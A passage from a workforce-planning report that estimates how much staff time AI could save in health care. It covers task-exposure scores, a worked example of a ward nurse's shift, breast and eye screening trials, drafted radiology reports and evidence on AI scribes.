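Radiology is also unusual, because few other services have seen demand grow by 5.9% a year. If AI cuts the work per case by 24% in a service where the number of cases is flat, the need for staff also falls by 24% and does not recover five years later. What happened to radiologists is therefore much less reassuring for planners of such services.

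## Breaking care jobs into tasks that AI can and cannot do

Planners can check Hinton's advice against the Royal College of Radiologists' estimate of how consultants divide their time. Few other care jobs have such an estimate, so planners usually have to make their own.

The planner first lists the tasks that make up the job and the minutes each one takes. The planner then rates how far AI could do or speed up each task, multiplies each rating by the task's share of working time, and adds up the results. The total is the job's task exposure, which is the share of its tasks, weighted here by time, that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Last, the planner considers which of these uses would be legal, safe and acceptable to patients.

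If a clinician has to approve the software's work, AI may assist staff with a task rather than replace them. HTN's *Primary Care News* (2025) describes a general practice, Elm Tree, where software carries out the administrative steps of handling blood test results but files each result only after a clinician presses "OK". A planner therefore has to allow some clinician time for every result, even though the task looks like one that software could do alone.

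Staff may also object to automating some tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 844 tasks in which 1,500 workers gave their views. Workers did not want some of the tasks automated, even where AI could do them.

### Where the minutes come from

Most exposure research takes its tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people do in 923 occupations. It lists 27 tasks for registered nurses. O\*NET also surveys workers about how often they do each task, and researchers can convert the answers into rough shares of working time. But how often someone does a task is a poor guide to how long it takes, and an American list may not match what nurses and care workers do in other countries. Planners have three other sources, which they can combine.

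| Source | Good for | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational database | A ready-made task list for every job | No minutes; describes an average job in one country |
| Time-and-motion study | Actual minutes, including interruptions | Costly, so samples are small; people may work differently when watched |
| Electronic record logs | Huge samples of screen work at little cost | Blind to work away from the screen; an open record may be unattended |
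| Staff diaries | Work that no computer records, such as home visits | People forget short tasks and round the long ones |

For a hospital ward, it makes sense to take screen time from the logs and have observers follow a few dozen shifts to record the other work. For home care, where staff work alone in people's homes, diaries may be the only affordable choice.

### Scoring whole jobs

The best-known scores did not use minutes. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of about 700 American occupations. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as computerisable or not, then used a statistical model to predict the rest from each job's characteristics. The estimated probability was 0.35% for healthcare social workers, 0.4% for doctors, 0.9% for registered nurses, 5.8% for licensed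 practical nurses, who have a shorter training, and 23% for the technologists who operate scanners.

More than a decade later, health services still employ doctors and nurses and often cannot find enough of them. This fits the low probabilities but is weak support for the method, because doctors and registered nurses were among the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had already labelled, in their case as "not computerisable". The model's estimates for these jobs therefore largely reproduced Frey and Osborne's own judgement.

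The probability that a whole job can be computerised is also the wrong quantity for workforce planning. A planner who knows that nursing has a 0.9% chance of being computerisable still doesn't know whether nurses will need 2% or 20% less time per patient.

### Administrative tasks in English general practice

Osborne later worked on *The Future of Healthcare* (Willis, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), which scored tasks instead of jobs. A researcher spent over 350 hours watching staff of every type in six English general practices. The team then checked its list of tasks through focus groups and an online survey of primary care staff. Separately, specialists in machine learning and robotics rated how far the technology of the time could automate various kinds of work, most of it outside health care. The team used those ratings to train a statistical model that linked skills and abilities to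 automatable work, then used the model to score the general practice tasks.

The researchers found that about 44% of the administrative tasks were mostly or completely automatable, but no whole job was. Answering the phone, writing letters, scanning documents and monitoring email looked the most promising to automate. Healthcare Leader reported that GPs, practice managers and phlebotomists, who take blood, had the least automatable administrative work. Scanning clerks had the most automatable work, and the researchers thought practices might stop needing them but could move them to other work.

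Planners need to convert the 44% from a share of tasks into a share of hours. Suppose a practice has 25 administrative tasks and software can take over 11 of them, which is 44%. If those 11 are small jobs that fill four hours of a 40-hour week, the practice saves 10% of the time. If the 11 include answering the phone, the practice could save more than half.

Willis and colleagues also warn that work that looks routine in a general practice is full of exceptions. But they did their fieldwork before large language models could draft a usable letter, so the technical ratings for letters and email are probably too low now.

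### The 2023 language-model scores

Most current research builds on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which rated each O\*NET task on whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Both human annotators and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, gave ratings. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose model is enough, 0.5 if the model would need additional software built around it, and 0 if neither would halve the time. The paper found that 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

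*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) averages these task scores for every occupation. The care jobs are far apart:

| Occupation | Tasks listed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Home health aides | 15 | 0.067 |
| Nursing assistants | 33 | 0.106 |
| Child, family and school social workers | 23 | 0.239 |
| Registered nurses | 27 | 0.333 |
| Family doctors | 13 | 0.423 |
| Radiologists | 30 | 0.483 |
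| Medical secretaries | 16 | 0.688 |
| Medical transcriptionists | 15 | 0.867 |

Transcriptionists type up doctors' dictation, and speech recognition had been taking over some of that work for years before 2023. Aides score low because most of their work is hands-on care. The ranking also differs from the one in 2013, when licensed practical nurses had a probability six times that of registered nurses. In 2023 they scored 0.239, lower than registered nurses, because language models are better at paperwork than at routine physical work.

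The nurses' score of 0.333 is a rough measure. Over 27 tasks it adds up to nine points, which could mean nine tasks that a chatbot speeds up directly, 18 that would all need extra software, or some mixture. Every task counts equally, however long it takes. A task that goes 30% faster with AI scores the same as one that AI can't help with, because a task counts only if AI at least halves the time it takes.

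The 2023 results depend heavily on the half credit given to tasks that need extra software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated them with other values. The number of Americans in occupations with a score above 0.5 is 5.5 million if such tasks get no credit and 74.1 million if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle which value is right, because it depends on how much unrealised potential should count today. But a health planner can ask the suppliers of hospital record systems whether the software exists and when they will install it.

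### Scores based on actual use

Newer measures start from what people do with AI. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matched work-related Claude use from August and November 2025 to 17,998 O\*NET tasks. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a task scores zero if it accounts for less than 0.0025% of the traffic, about 100 queries, or if its 2023 exposure score was below 0.5.

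Because of that second rule, the measure misses any use of AI in tasks that the 2023 raters had dismissed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) therefore objects to treating such hybrid scores as independent evidence of adoption. These scores also cover only one company's products, so a hospital's use of an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record) may not be counted. A low usage score is therefore almost uninformative for care planning, but a high one does at least show that people find AI useful for the task.

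### How public bodies use the scores

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations. BLS staff used exposure scores by Felten and colleagues, and later the 2023 language-model scores, to choose which occupations to study. They then looked at each one for evidence that AI would change employment. BLS does not put the scores into its projection model.

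*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains that BLS adjusts a projection only when research supports a clear expectation. In the 2010s, BLS rightly made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. For photo processing, BLS anticipated the effect of digital cameras and projected a 23.6% fall in employment between 2004 and 2014, but employment actually fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800.

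None of the AI case studies by Machovec and colleagues is a care job. They project 4.4% fewer insurance claims adjusters by 2033 and 5.2% more lawyers, reasoning that lawyers will work faster but must still review AI's output. In BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, a factsheet updated in August 2026, most of the expected changes are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. BLS accepts that AI could speed up technological change, but its projections still assume the historical pace. A ministry can't undo a cut in training places as easily as BLS can correct that assumption, which it can do every year.

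Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) covers the whole Australian labour market and gives each occupation one score for automation and one for augmentation, which correspond roughly to substitution and assistance. The augmentation scores are generally higher, especially in professional and clerical jobs, and Jobs and Skills Australia concludes that generative AI is more likely to augment jobs than replace them. But assistance can also reduce the number of staff needed.

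### A ward nurse's shift

An invented example shows how to use exposure to estimate staffing. A nurse works 480 minutes on a general hospital ward, excluding breaks. A task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes. The last column assumes that AI halves the time for every exposed task, and subtracts from that saving the time the nurse needs to check the result.

| Task | Minutes | Exposed minutes | Saving after checking |
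|---|---|---|---|
| Washing, moving and other hands-on care | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving medicines | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Observations and safety checks | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Talking with patients and families | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking, fetching and waiting | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes and care plans | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Handover between shifts | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Discharge papers and referrals | 24 | 24 | 10 |
| Orders and messages | 16 | 16 | 6 |
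| **Total** | **480** | **144** | **52** |

Four of the nine tasks (44%) are exposed to AI, but they take up only 30% of the time. Halving the time spent on them would save 72 minutes, or 52 after subtracting 20 minutes for checking.

The ward will get only part of those 52 minutes. If nurses use the tool in 75% of eligible cases (the adoption rate), the saving falls to 39 minutes. If the ward then turns only two thirds of that time into care or lower staffing (the realisation rate), because some of it comes in periods too short to use, the saving falls to 26 minutes, or 5.4% of the shift.

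For a country with 10,000 FTE ward nurses, the calculation supports a cut of about 540 posts, and only if hospitals put all of the usable time into lower staffing rather than better care. A planner who equated 30% exposure with 30% fewer nurses would instead cut 3,000.

Even 540 may be too many. Six nurses on duty save 156 minutes between them, less than a third of one nurse's shift. That isn't enough for the ward to manage with one fewer nurse, and a rule on the number of patients per nurse may forbid any reduction. At this rate, a ward needs about 19 nurses on duty to save one nurse's full shift.

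The order of tasks also affects how much time AI can save. Lund and colleagues discuss a model by Demirer and others in which AI takes over chains of neighbouring steps. Adjacent tasks are easier to hand over together than tasks scattered among others. A medical secretary may spend a whole morning on letters, but a nurse writes notes between patients, so AI is likely to save less time on a ward than in an office, even if the same share of the work is exposed to it.

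People who expect large savings can fairly object that these assumptions are too cautious. Suppose AI removes 80% of the exposed time, or 115 minutes, checking takes 15 minutes, nurses use the tools in 95% of cases, and the ward puts every saved minute to use. Each nurse then saves 95 minutes, or 20% of the shift. Six nurses would together save 570 minutes, enough in principle to run the ward with five. Both estimates use the same task list, so the difference between 5% and 20% comes entirely from assumptions that an exposure score does not include.

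### Re-rating scores for the models of late 2026

An exposure score depends on which AI system the raters had in mind. The 2023 scores were based on GPT-4, and by one index of model ability that Lund and colleagues cite, the best models of mid-2026 were 26% ahead of it. Tests of whole pieces of work show a bigger change. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance computer projects somewhat resemble the 144 minutes of paperwork in the nurse's shift, though not nursing as a whole.

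Newer ratings of AI exposure are higher on some measures and lower on others. In 2026, Mouchel and colleagues had seven models re-rate all 18,796 O\*NET tasks, assuming an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software with the worker's own access rights. Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than the 13.5% of 2023. Yet the average score fell from 0.348 to 0.311, because the models gave much less credit for software that nobody has built yet. Healthcare practitioners were among the groups whose scores fell furthest. In a version also adjusted to match Claude use, the score for general paediatricians dropped from 0.48 to 0.05.

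This does not mean that AI has become less useful to paediatricians. The models had to score each task by its most time-consuming part, which in a clinic is often the examination. Many of the zero-scoring tasks for which people still used Claude included some drafting or record keeping. The raters were also fairly small models judging what larger ones can do, which may have made them cautious. Without news and research extracts, workplace details or instructions to split up the task, the same seven models gave an average score of 0.465, well above the 2023 figure.

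Scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and others applied the 2023 questions with three newer models, the highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work, as much of nursing does. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used different questions and got steadier results, with averages from three recent models ranging only from 29 to 33 out of 100. Those scores agreed closely with the 2023 ones across all tasks, with correlations of about 0.92, but only weakly once physical tasks were left out, at around 0.4. The two measures therefore agree mainly on which work is physical, and are much less help in deciding which parts of a nurse's desk work AI can do.

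Planners who re-rate a job should therefore record which AI system they assume and the date, and ask how many minutes it would save, preferably as a range, rather than whether it would at least halve the time. They should use several models to do the rating, since one may be an outlier. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages ratings from eight models, six of which have openly available weights, so that others can repeat the exercise even if a company withdraws its model. People who do the job should check the ratings, ideally by timing the tool on real cases. Mouchel and colleagues admit that their own index has no such outside check.

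Tasks that AI could do only with new software belong in a separate column, with the date that software is expected. In the nurse example, observations and safety checks scored zero because a chatbot can't take a patient's pulse. If wearable sensors fed readings into the record and halved the 56 minutes these tasks take, the exposed share of the shift would rise from 30% to 42%, and the optimistic saving from 20% to about 25%. Whether that happens by 2030 depends more on hospitals buying and connecting the sensors than on the next language model.

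## Reading scans and screening images: how much work AI removes

Three European studies covering more than 680,000 women have tested AI for reading images in working breast screening programmes. They give planners better evidence than exposure scores do. In the best of the three, AI removed 44% of the readings. The saving in staff is much smaller because breast radiologists spend only a small part of their week reading these images.

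### Two readers for every mammogram

In most organised breast screening programmes in Europe, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the routine in Norway. Each reader scores each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either reader gives a score of 2 or more, a consensus meeting of two or three radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a meeting, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis. The second reader therefore spends most of the time confirming that nothing is wrong.

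AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, or it can sort mammograms by risk so that one radiologist reads the low-risk ones and two read the rest. Either way, a radiologist still reads every mammogram, so these methods can remove at most half of the readings.

Replacing one of the two human readers with AI rarely halves the human workload. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated this change on 275,900 cases from two countries and found that human workload would fall by 30% to 44.8%. The share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, presumably because software and a radiologist disagree more often than two radiologists do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the same change with Google's software on 115,973 mammograms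 from England's NHS and estimated that it would save 32% of reading time.

### Sweden, Germany and Denmark

The strongest evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began using AI in its routine screening programme in November 2021 and compared results from before and after the change.

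| | MASAI | PRAIM | Capital Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Before and after |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 | 118,997 |
| Change in readings | −44.2% | Not measured | −33.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 5.7 and 6.7 | 7.0 and 8.2 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, without and with AI | 20 and 22 (first 80,033 women) | 38.3 and 37.4 | 30.9 and 24.6 |

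In MASAI the software scored each examination, sent the high-risk ones to two radiologists and the others to one, and marked suspicious areas on the images. By 2025 the trial had shown that radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The remaining worry was that a single reader might miss dangerous tumours that a second would have caught. Such tumours tend to appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screen and the next scheduled one.

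*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, since the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the difference is 82 cases against 93, which could easily be chance. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity, and this difference is less likely to be chance.

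This removes the main safety objection to dropping many second readings, at least in a programme like Sweden's. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews the studies published from 2015 to 2025 and finds that the accuracy of AI working alone varies so much between studies that a new programme has to test the software on its own images. In the NHS study, for example, the researchers had to reset the thresholds of Google's software when they ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, because the incoming images differed from the earlier ones.

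PRAIM covered 12 sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, a variety that MASAI lacks. Its weakness is that the radiologists decided case by case whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read quickly through the examinations that the AI had labelled normal, then went back to their old software for the difficult ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this statistically, and its checks suggest that the correction worked.

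Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, so the study did not test a reduction in workload, although it is often cited for one. Eisemann and colleagues mention a 56.7% saving, which comes from a later calculation that assumes nobody reads the examinations the AI labelled normal. They also found that radiologists spent 43% less time on those examinations than on the others. This compares easy cases with hard ones, rather than work with and without AI, because the researchers could not time the control group.

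The Danish figures come from *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues. They show a third of readings saved (38,977 of 116,492) in a routine service rather than a trial. The reported improvements in quality need more caution, because women waited a median of 993 days between screens in the AI period and 845 days before it, which gave tumours almost five more months to grow to a visible size. The longer wait probably does not explain all of the improvement. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (2026), by Ilse Vejborg, who runs the programme, shows that detection also rose among women who had waited equally long. Among those who waited 2.33 to 2.66 years, it rose from 0.64% to 0.96%.

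The Danish recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, but it had been 2.5% in the 2018 to 2020 screening round, according to Vejborg's own slides. AI may have reduced recalls, or the rate may have returned to normal after an unusual year.

### From readings to staff

Screening 100,000 women with two readings each takes 200,000 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112,000, the same number as if one radiologist read the images of 88,000 women and two read those of the other 12,000.

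In a programme that screens 100,000 women, the 88,000 readings saved amount to about 1.2 full-time equivalent (FTE) radiologists. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute per reading, for a total of 1,467 hours. The allowance is generous, as the Norwegian database shows a mean of 41 seconds and a median of 25. They count 1,260 hours in a radiologist's working year, based on 180 days of seven hours, after subtracting time for meetings, education, breaks and sick leave.

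Planners can do the same calculation using the share of the working week that a task takes. If reading screening images takes 20% of a breast radiologist's time, a 44% cut in that reading reduces the total workload by 0.20 × 0.44, or about 9%. The radiologist spends the rest of the week on biopsies, consensus meetings, recalled patients and women with symptoms.

Even 20% is probably too high. Hovda and colleagues collected figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres and found that screen-reading took 9% of radiologists' working time on average, ranging from 5% at one of the largest centres to 21% at a small one. At the Norwegian average, the cut in screen-reading found in MASAI would reduce radiologists' total work by 4%. If AI replaced one reader on every case, Norway would save 3.3 of 70.7 FTE, with less than half a post saved at any one centre.

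The readings that AI removes are the quicker ones. In PRAIM, examinations labelled normal took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 seconds for the others. If normal examinations make up 56.7% of readings, they account for only about 43% of reading time, so removing them saves a smaller share of hours than of readings.

A small change in the recall rate can matter more than any of this. A recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time in Norway, and Vejborg equates one with 30 to 50 single readings. At an hour each, 1,467 extra recalls among 100,000 women would take up all 1,467 hours saved, so a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in the recall rate would cancel the saving. Among the first 80,033 women in MASAI, the rate was 0.2 points higher with AI, which would take up about a seventh of the hours saved.

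In one of Hovda and colleagues' scenarios, the Norwegian recall rate instead falls from 3.2% to 2.0%, which saves 2.4 FTE on top of the 3.3 FTE from replacing a reader. The total is 8% of all breast radiologists' time. People who expect useful savings from AI can point to this scenario and to how quickly a programme can start. The Capital Region bought and installed its system in three months, while a new breast radiologist takes more than a decade to train.

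None of the three studies counted posts before and after AI was introduced. Lauritzen says in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* that AI frees radiologists for high-risk screens and for patients who need follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in this way, so Sweden could supply those counts within a few years if someone collects them. Until then, the 4% to 9% is only time freed, and planners still have to apply a realisation rate to it.

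### Countries with one reader

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram. Screening 100,000 women therefore takes 100,000 readings, and software that sends low-risk women to a single reader saves none of them. To save labour, AI would have to speed up the one reading or make it unnecessary. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines the second option, called rule-out, in which no radiologist reads the lowest-risk images. More than 99% of American screening mammograms show no cancer, so the potential saving is large, but removing the only reader is a bigger step than removing one of two.

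A country where only one radiologist reads each scan might gain more from better decisions than from fewer readings. American radiologists recall more women than European ones do, so software that safely reduced recalls would reduce the longest task in the process. European trials can't show whether software would do this in the United States. Two American radiologists, Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald, urged some scepticism in an editorial on the Danish study that RSNA summarises, because American clinics used an older generation of detection software for decades without readings becoming more accurate.

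The same limit applies to most hospital imaging. One radiologist usually reports a CT or MRI scan, so a planner can't apply the 44% to radiology as a whole.

### Scotland's eye screening

Scotland has a much longer record with software that grades images. Diabetes can damage the retina, and patients often notice nothing until the damage is advanced. *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015) describes a national service that started in 2003 and invites every eligible patient to have their retinas photographed. The service's software helps grade the photographs and can generate appointments and referrals to hospital eye clinics.

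*Blindness and visual impairment due to retinal diseases* describes how the service was staffed at three levels. A trainee screener, such as a nurse, decided whether a patient had any retinopathy. A trained screener, such as an optometrist, decided whether the patient might need laser treatment, and an ophthalmologist confirmed the decision. Software that separates healthy eyes from damaged ones takes over work at the first level, which has the most images and needs the least training. It does little to increase the supply of ophthalmologists, which takes far longer to change.

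The argument for automation was mainly about money. In a comparison in the same article, people graded more accurately than software, but each extra case they found cost £4,000. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (2011), Goatman, Charnley and colleagues ran a commercial grading system on 8,271 screening episodes from south London. In 4.2% of these episodes, the photographs were too poor to assess, and those patients need another look or appointment however good the software is.

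These evaluations measured accuracy and cost, so they do not show how automation affected the number of graders. Headcount alone wouldn't show the effect of automation either, because the number of people with diabetes also changes. The useful measure would be grader FTE per 10,000 patients screened, before and after the software is introduced. Any service about to automate should record this figure now.

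Newer eye-screening software can work without a human grader. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes, in which one such system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. At that specificity, the software wrongly flags 93 of every 1,000 people without disease, and somebody has to examine them.

### Images that no radiologist reads

MASAI's 44% saving is already close to the 50% limit for any system in which a radiologist reads every mammogram once, and better software can't raise that limit. The trial used version 1.7 of the AI software Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian images. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Larger savings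 would have to come from leaving low-risk images to the software alone, and an improvement of this kind makes that safer.

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara, which makes the software in PRAIM, obtained an EU safety certification for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist involved. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls it the first clearance of its kind. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, at least one radiologist still reads all remaining examinations, and the company monitors performance at each site.

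This could reduce readings by much more than sorting does. If the software cleared 56.7% of examinations, as in PRAIM's calculation, and two radiologists read the rest, screening 100,000 women would take 86,600 readings instead of 200,000. With one radiologist reading the rest, it would take 43,300, a cut of 78%. That 78% cut would free almost 16% of the week in a job that is 20% screen-reading, and 7% at the Norwegian average share of screen-reading.

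Whether this is safe depends on what it is compared with. In Copenhagen, radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 examinations that the software had rated low-risk, or one in about 3,800. Vejborg explains that all 14 were new or had changed since the last screen, and that only the radiologists could compare the images with earlier ones. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations labelled normal. Without a reader, all of these would have been missed at that screen. But Eisemann and colleagues calculate that even without those 20, AI-supported screening would have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading, because the software also alerted radiologists to tumours they had overlooked.

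Removing radiologists from every case could create enough extra false alarms to offset much of the saving. Vejborg's group simulated this on 114,421 examinations from before 2016, with the software set to find as many cancers as the radiologists had. False alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. If each recall takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings, the extra 3,718 false alarms would have used up 112,000 to 186,000 of the 229,000 readings saved. The software has improved since then, but planners should still find out how many false alarms it produces before estimating the savings.

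Chest X-rays are the other main candidate. The imaging company Sectra recently bought Oxipit, whose software removes normal chest X-rays from the radiologist's list, according to the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine's *AI in Practice*. The description comes from a promotional webinar notice and gives no figures. Suppose a hospital group takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, the software clears 30% of them, and a radiologist would have spent a minute on each. The software would save 500 hours a year, or 0.4 FTE. Chest X-rays are numerous but quick to read, so clearing them shortens the queue more than it reduces the number of radiologists needed.

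Other software adds work by finding more in the same images that needs follow-up. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a multinational study in which AI analysed nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays and helped to identify 209 undiagnosed cancers, or about one for every 2,400 X-rays. This clearly benefits those patients, but both the cancers and the false alarms lead to extra scans, biopsies and clinic visits. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which of the software's findings are real.

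### Drafted reports and AI-based practices

Software that drafts the whole report could save more staff time than any use of AI in breast screening, because reporting takes up almost half of a British consultant radiologist's time. A tool that made reporting 20% faster would free almost 10% of their week, more than twice the share that MASAI's cut in screen reading would free in an average Norwegian breast centre.

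Direct evidence for such a gain is still thin. The most recent comes from Aidoc, an imaging software company, which released results for its investigational product First Read on 30 November 2026. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a review of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, in which specialist radiologists judged reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. This is a sensible way to test quality, and a draft that lowered quality would be useless however fast it was. But a quality review doesn't measure how many minutes a radiologist saves. Planners need studies that time the whole task, from opening the scan to signing the report, including time spent correcting errors in the draft.

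Some American companies have built whole radiology practices around these tools. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that these "AI-native" practices claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. They may be right. A new practice can design its work around the software from the start, while a hospital has to fit it into old systems, so these companies could well show what is possible some years before public services achieve it.

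Before using one of these figures in a national plan, a planner would need to know which scans the practice accepts, because a radiologist who reads mostly simple X-rays will get through more cases per hour than one who reads complex MRI. When a practice works remotely, the hospital that sends the scans still handles the specialist meetings, the procedures and much of the advice to other doctors, so the practice's radiologists would report more scans a day than hospital consultants even without AI.

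## Clinical notes and administration: how much time is saved and where it goes

AI scribes draft doctors' consultation notes, much as other software drafts radiologists' reports. Planners have better evidence about scribes than about most imaging software, because several health systems have logged how long clinicians spend on notes and counted the patients they see. In the largest study, clinicians with a scribe saved 16 minutes of note-writing for every eight hours of appointments and saw about one extra patient a fortnight.

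### Which minutes a scribe can save

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) describes how doctors use an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The doctor asks everyone in the room for consent and starts recording with a smartphone app. Soon after the recording ends, a draft note appears in the patient's electronic record. This is assistance rather than substitution, because the doctor still reviews, edits and signs the note.

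An AI scribe reduces only the time spent writing notes. The doctor still has to examine the patient, order tests, read earlier records and answer messages, and must also check the scribe's draft. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that in simulated primary care visits, writing took 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, but the visits were not significantly shorter.

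How the saved time is used also depends on when doctors write their notes. Doctors who type during appointments can use the time to talk to the patient or call in the next one sooner. If they write their notes in the evening, they finish work earlier, which is welcome but doesn't add appointments.

### Minutes, patients and burnout in four studies

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of writing notes. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin that gave 66 practitioners a scribe in three waves, in random order, so that those still waiting served as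 the comparison.

The other two studies were not randomised. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five American academic centres with 6,772 who did not. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Great Ormond Street Hospital, 2026) reports an NHS evaluation across London in which observers timed 104 clinicians, first without a scribe and then with one.

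| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Five US centres | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised, two months | Randomised order, 24 weeks | Adopters against non-adopters | Before and after |
| Use of the scribe | 30% to 34% of visits | 71% (median) | At least half of visits for 32% of adopters | Every timed consultation in the second phase |
| Time | 23 seconds less per note (Nabla); no clear change (DAX) | 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day | 16 minutes less on notes per eight patient hours | Consultations down from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes |
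| Patients seen | Not an outcome | Not an outcome | 0.49 more a week | A&E only: 9.10 to 10.36 a shift |
| Burnout | Scores about 7% better | High work exhaustion down from 56% to 35% | Not measured | Lower mental workload |

The two randomised trials differ mainly in how much people used the tool. At UCLA, time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. That 23-second difference would save a doctor less than eight minutes over a day of 20 notes. With DAX, the difference from the control group was only five seconds, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*.

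But the UCLA average includes the 70% of visits in which Nabla users left the scribe off. If the whole saving came from the other 30%, it was about 78 seconds per scribed note, or 26 minutes for 20 patients. That is probably too high for an average visit, since doctors will have picked the visits where the scribe helped most. It is still close to the result in Wisconsin, where only practitioners willing to use the tool could join.

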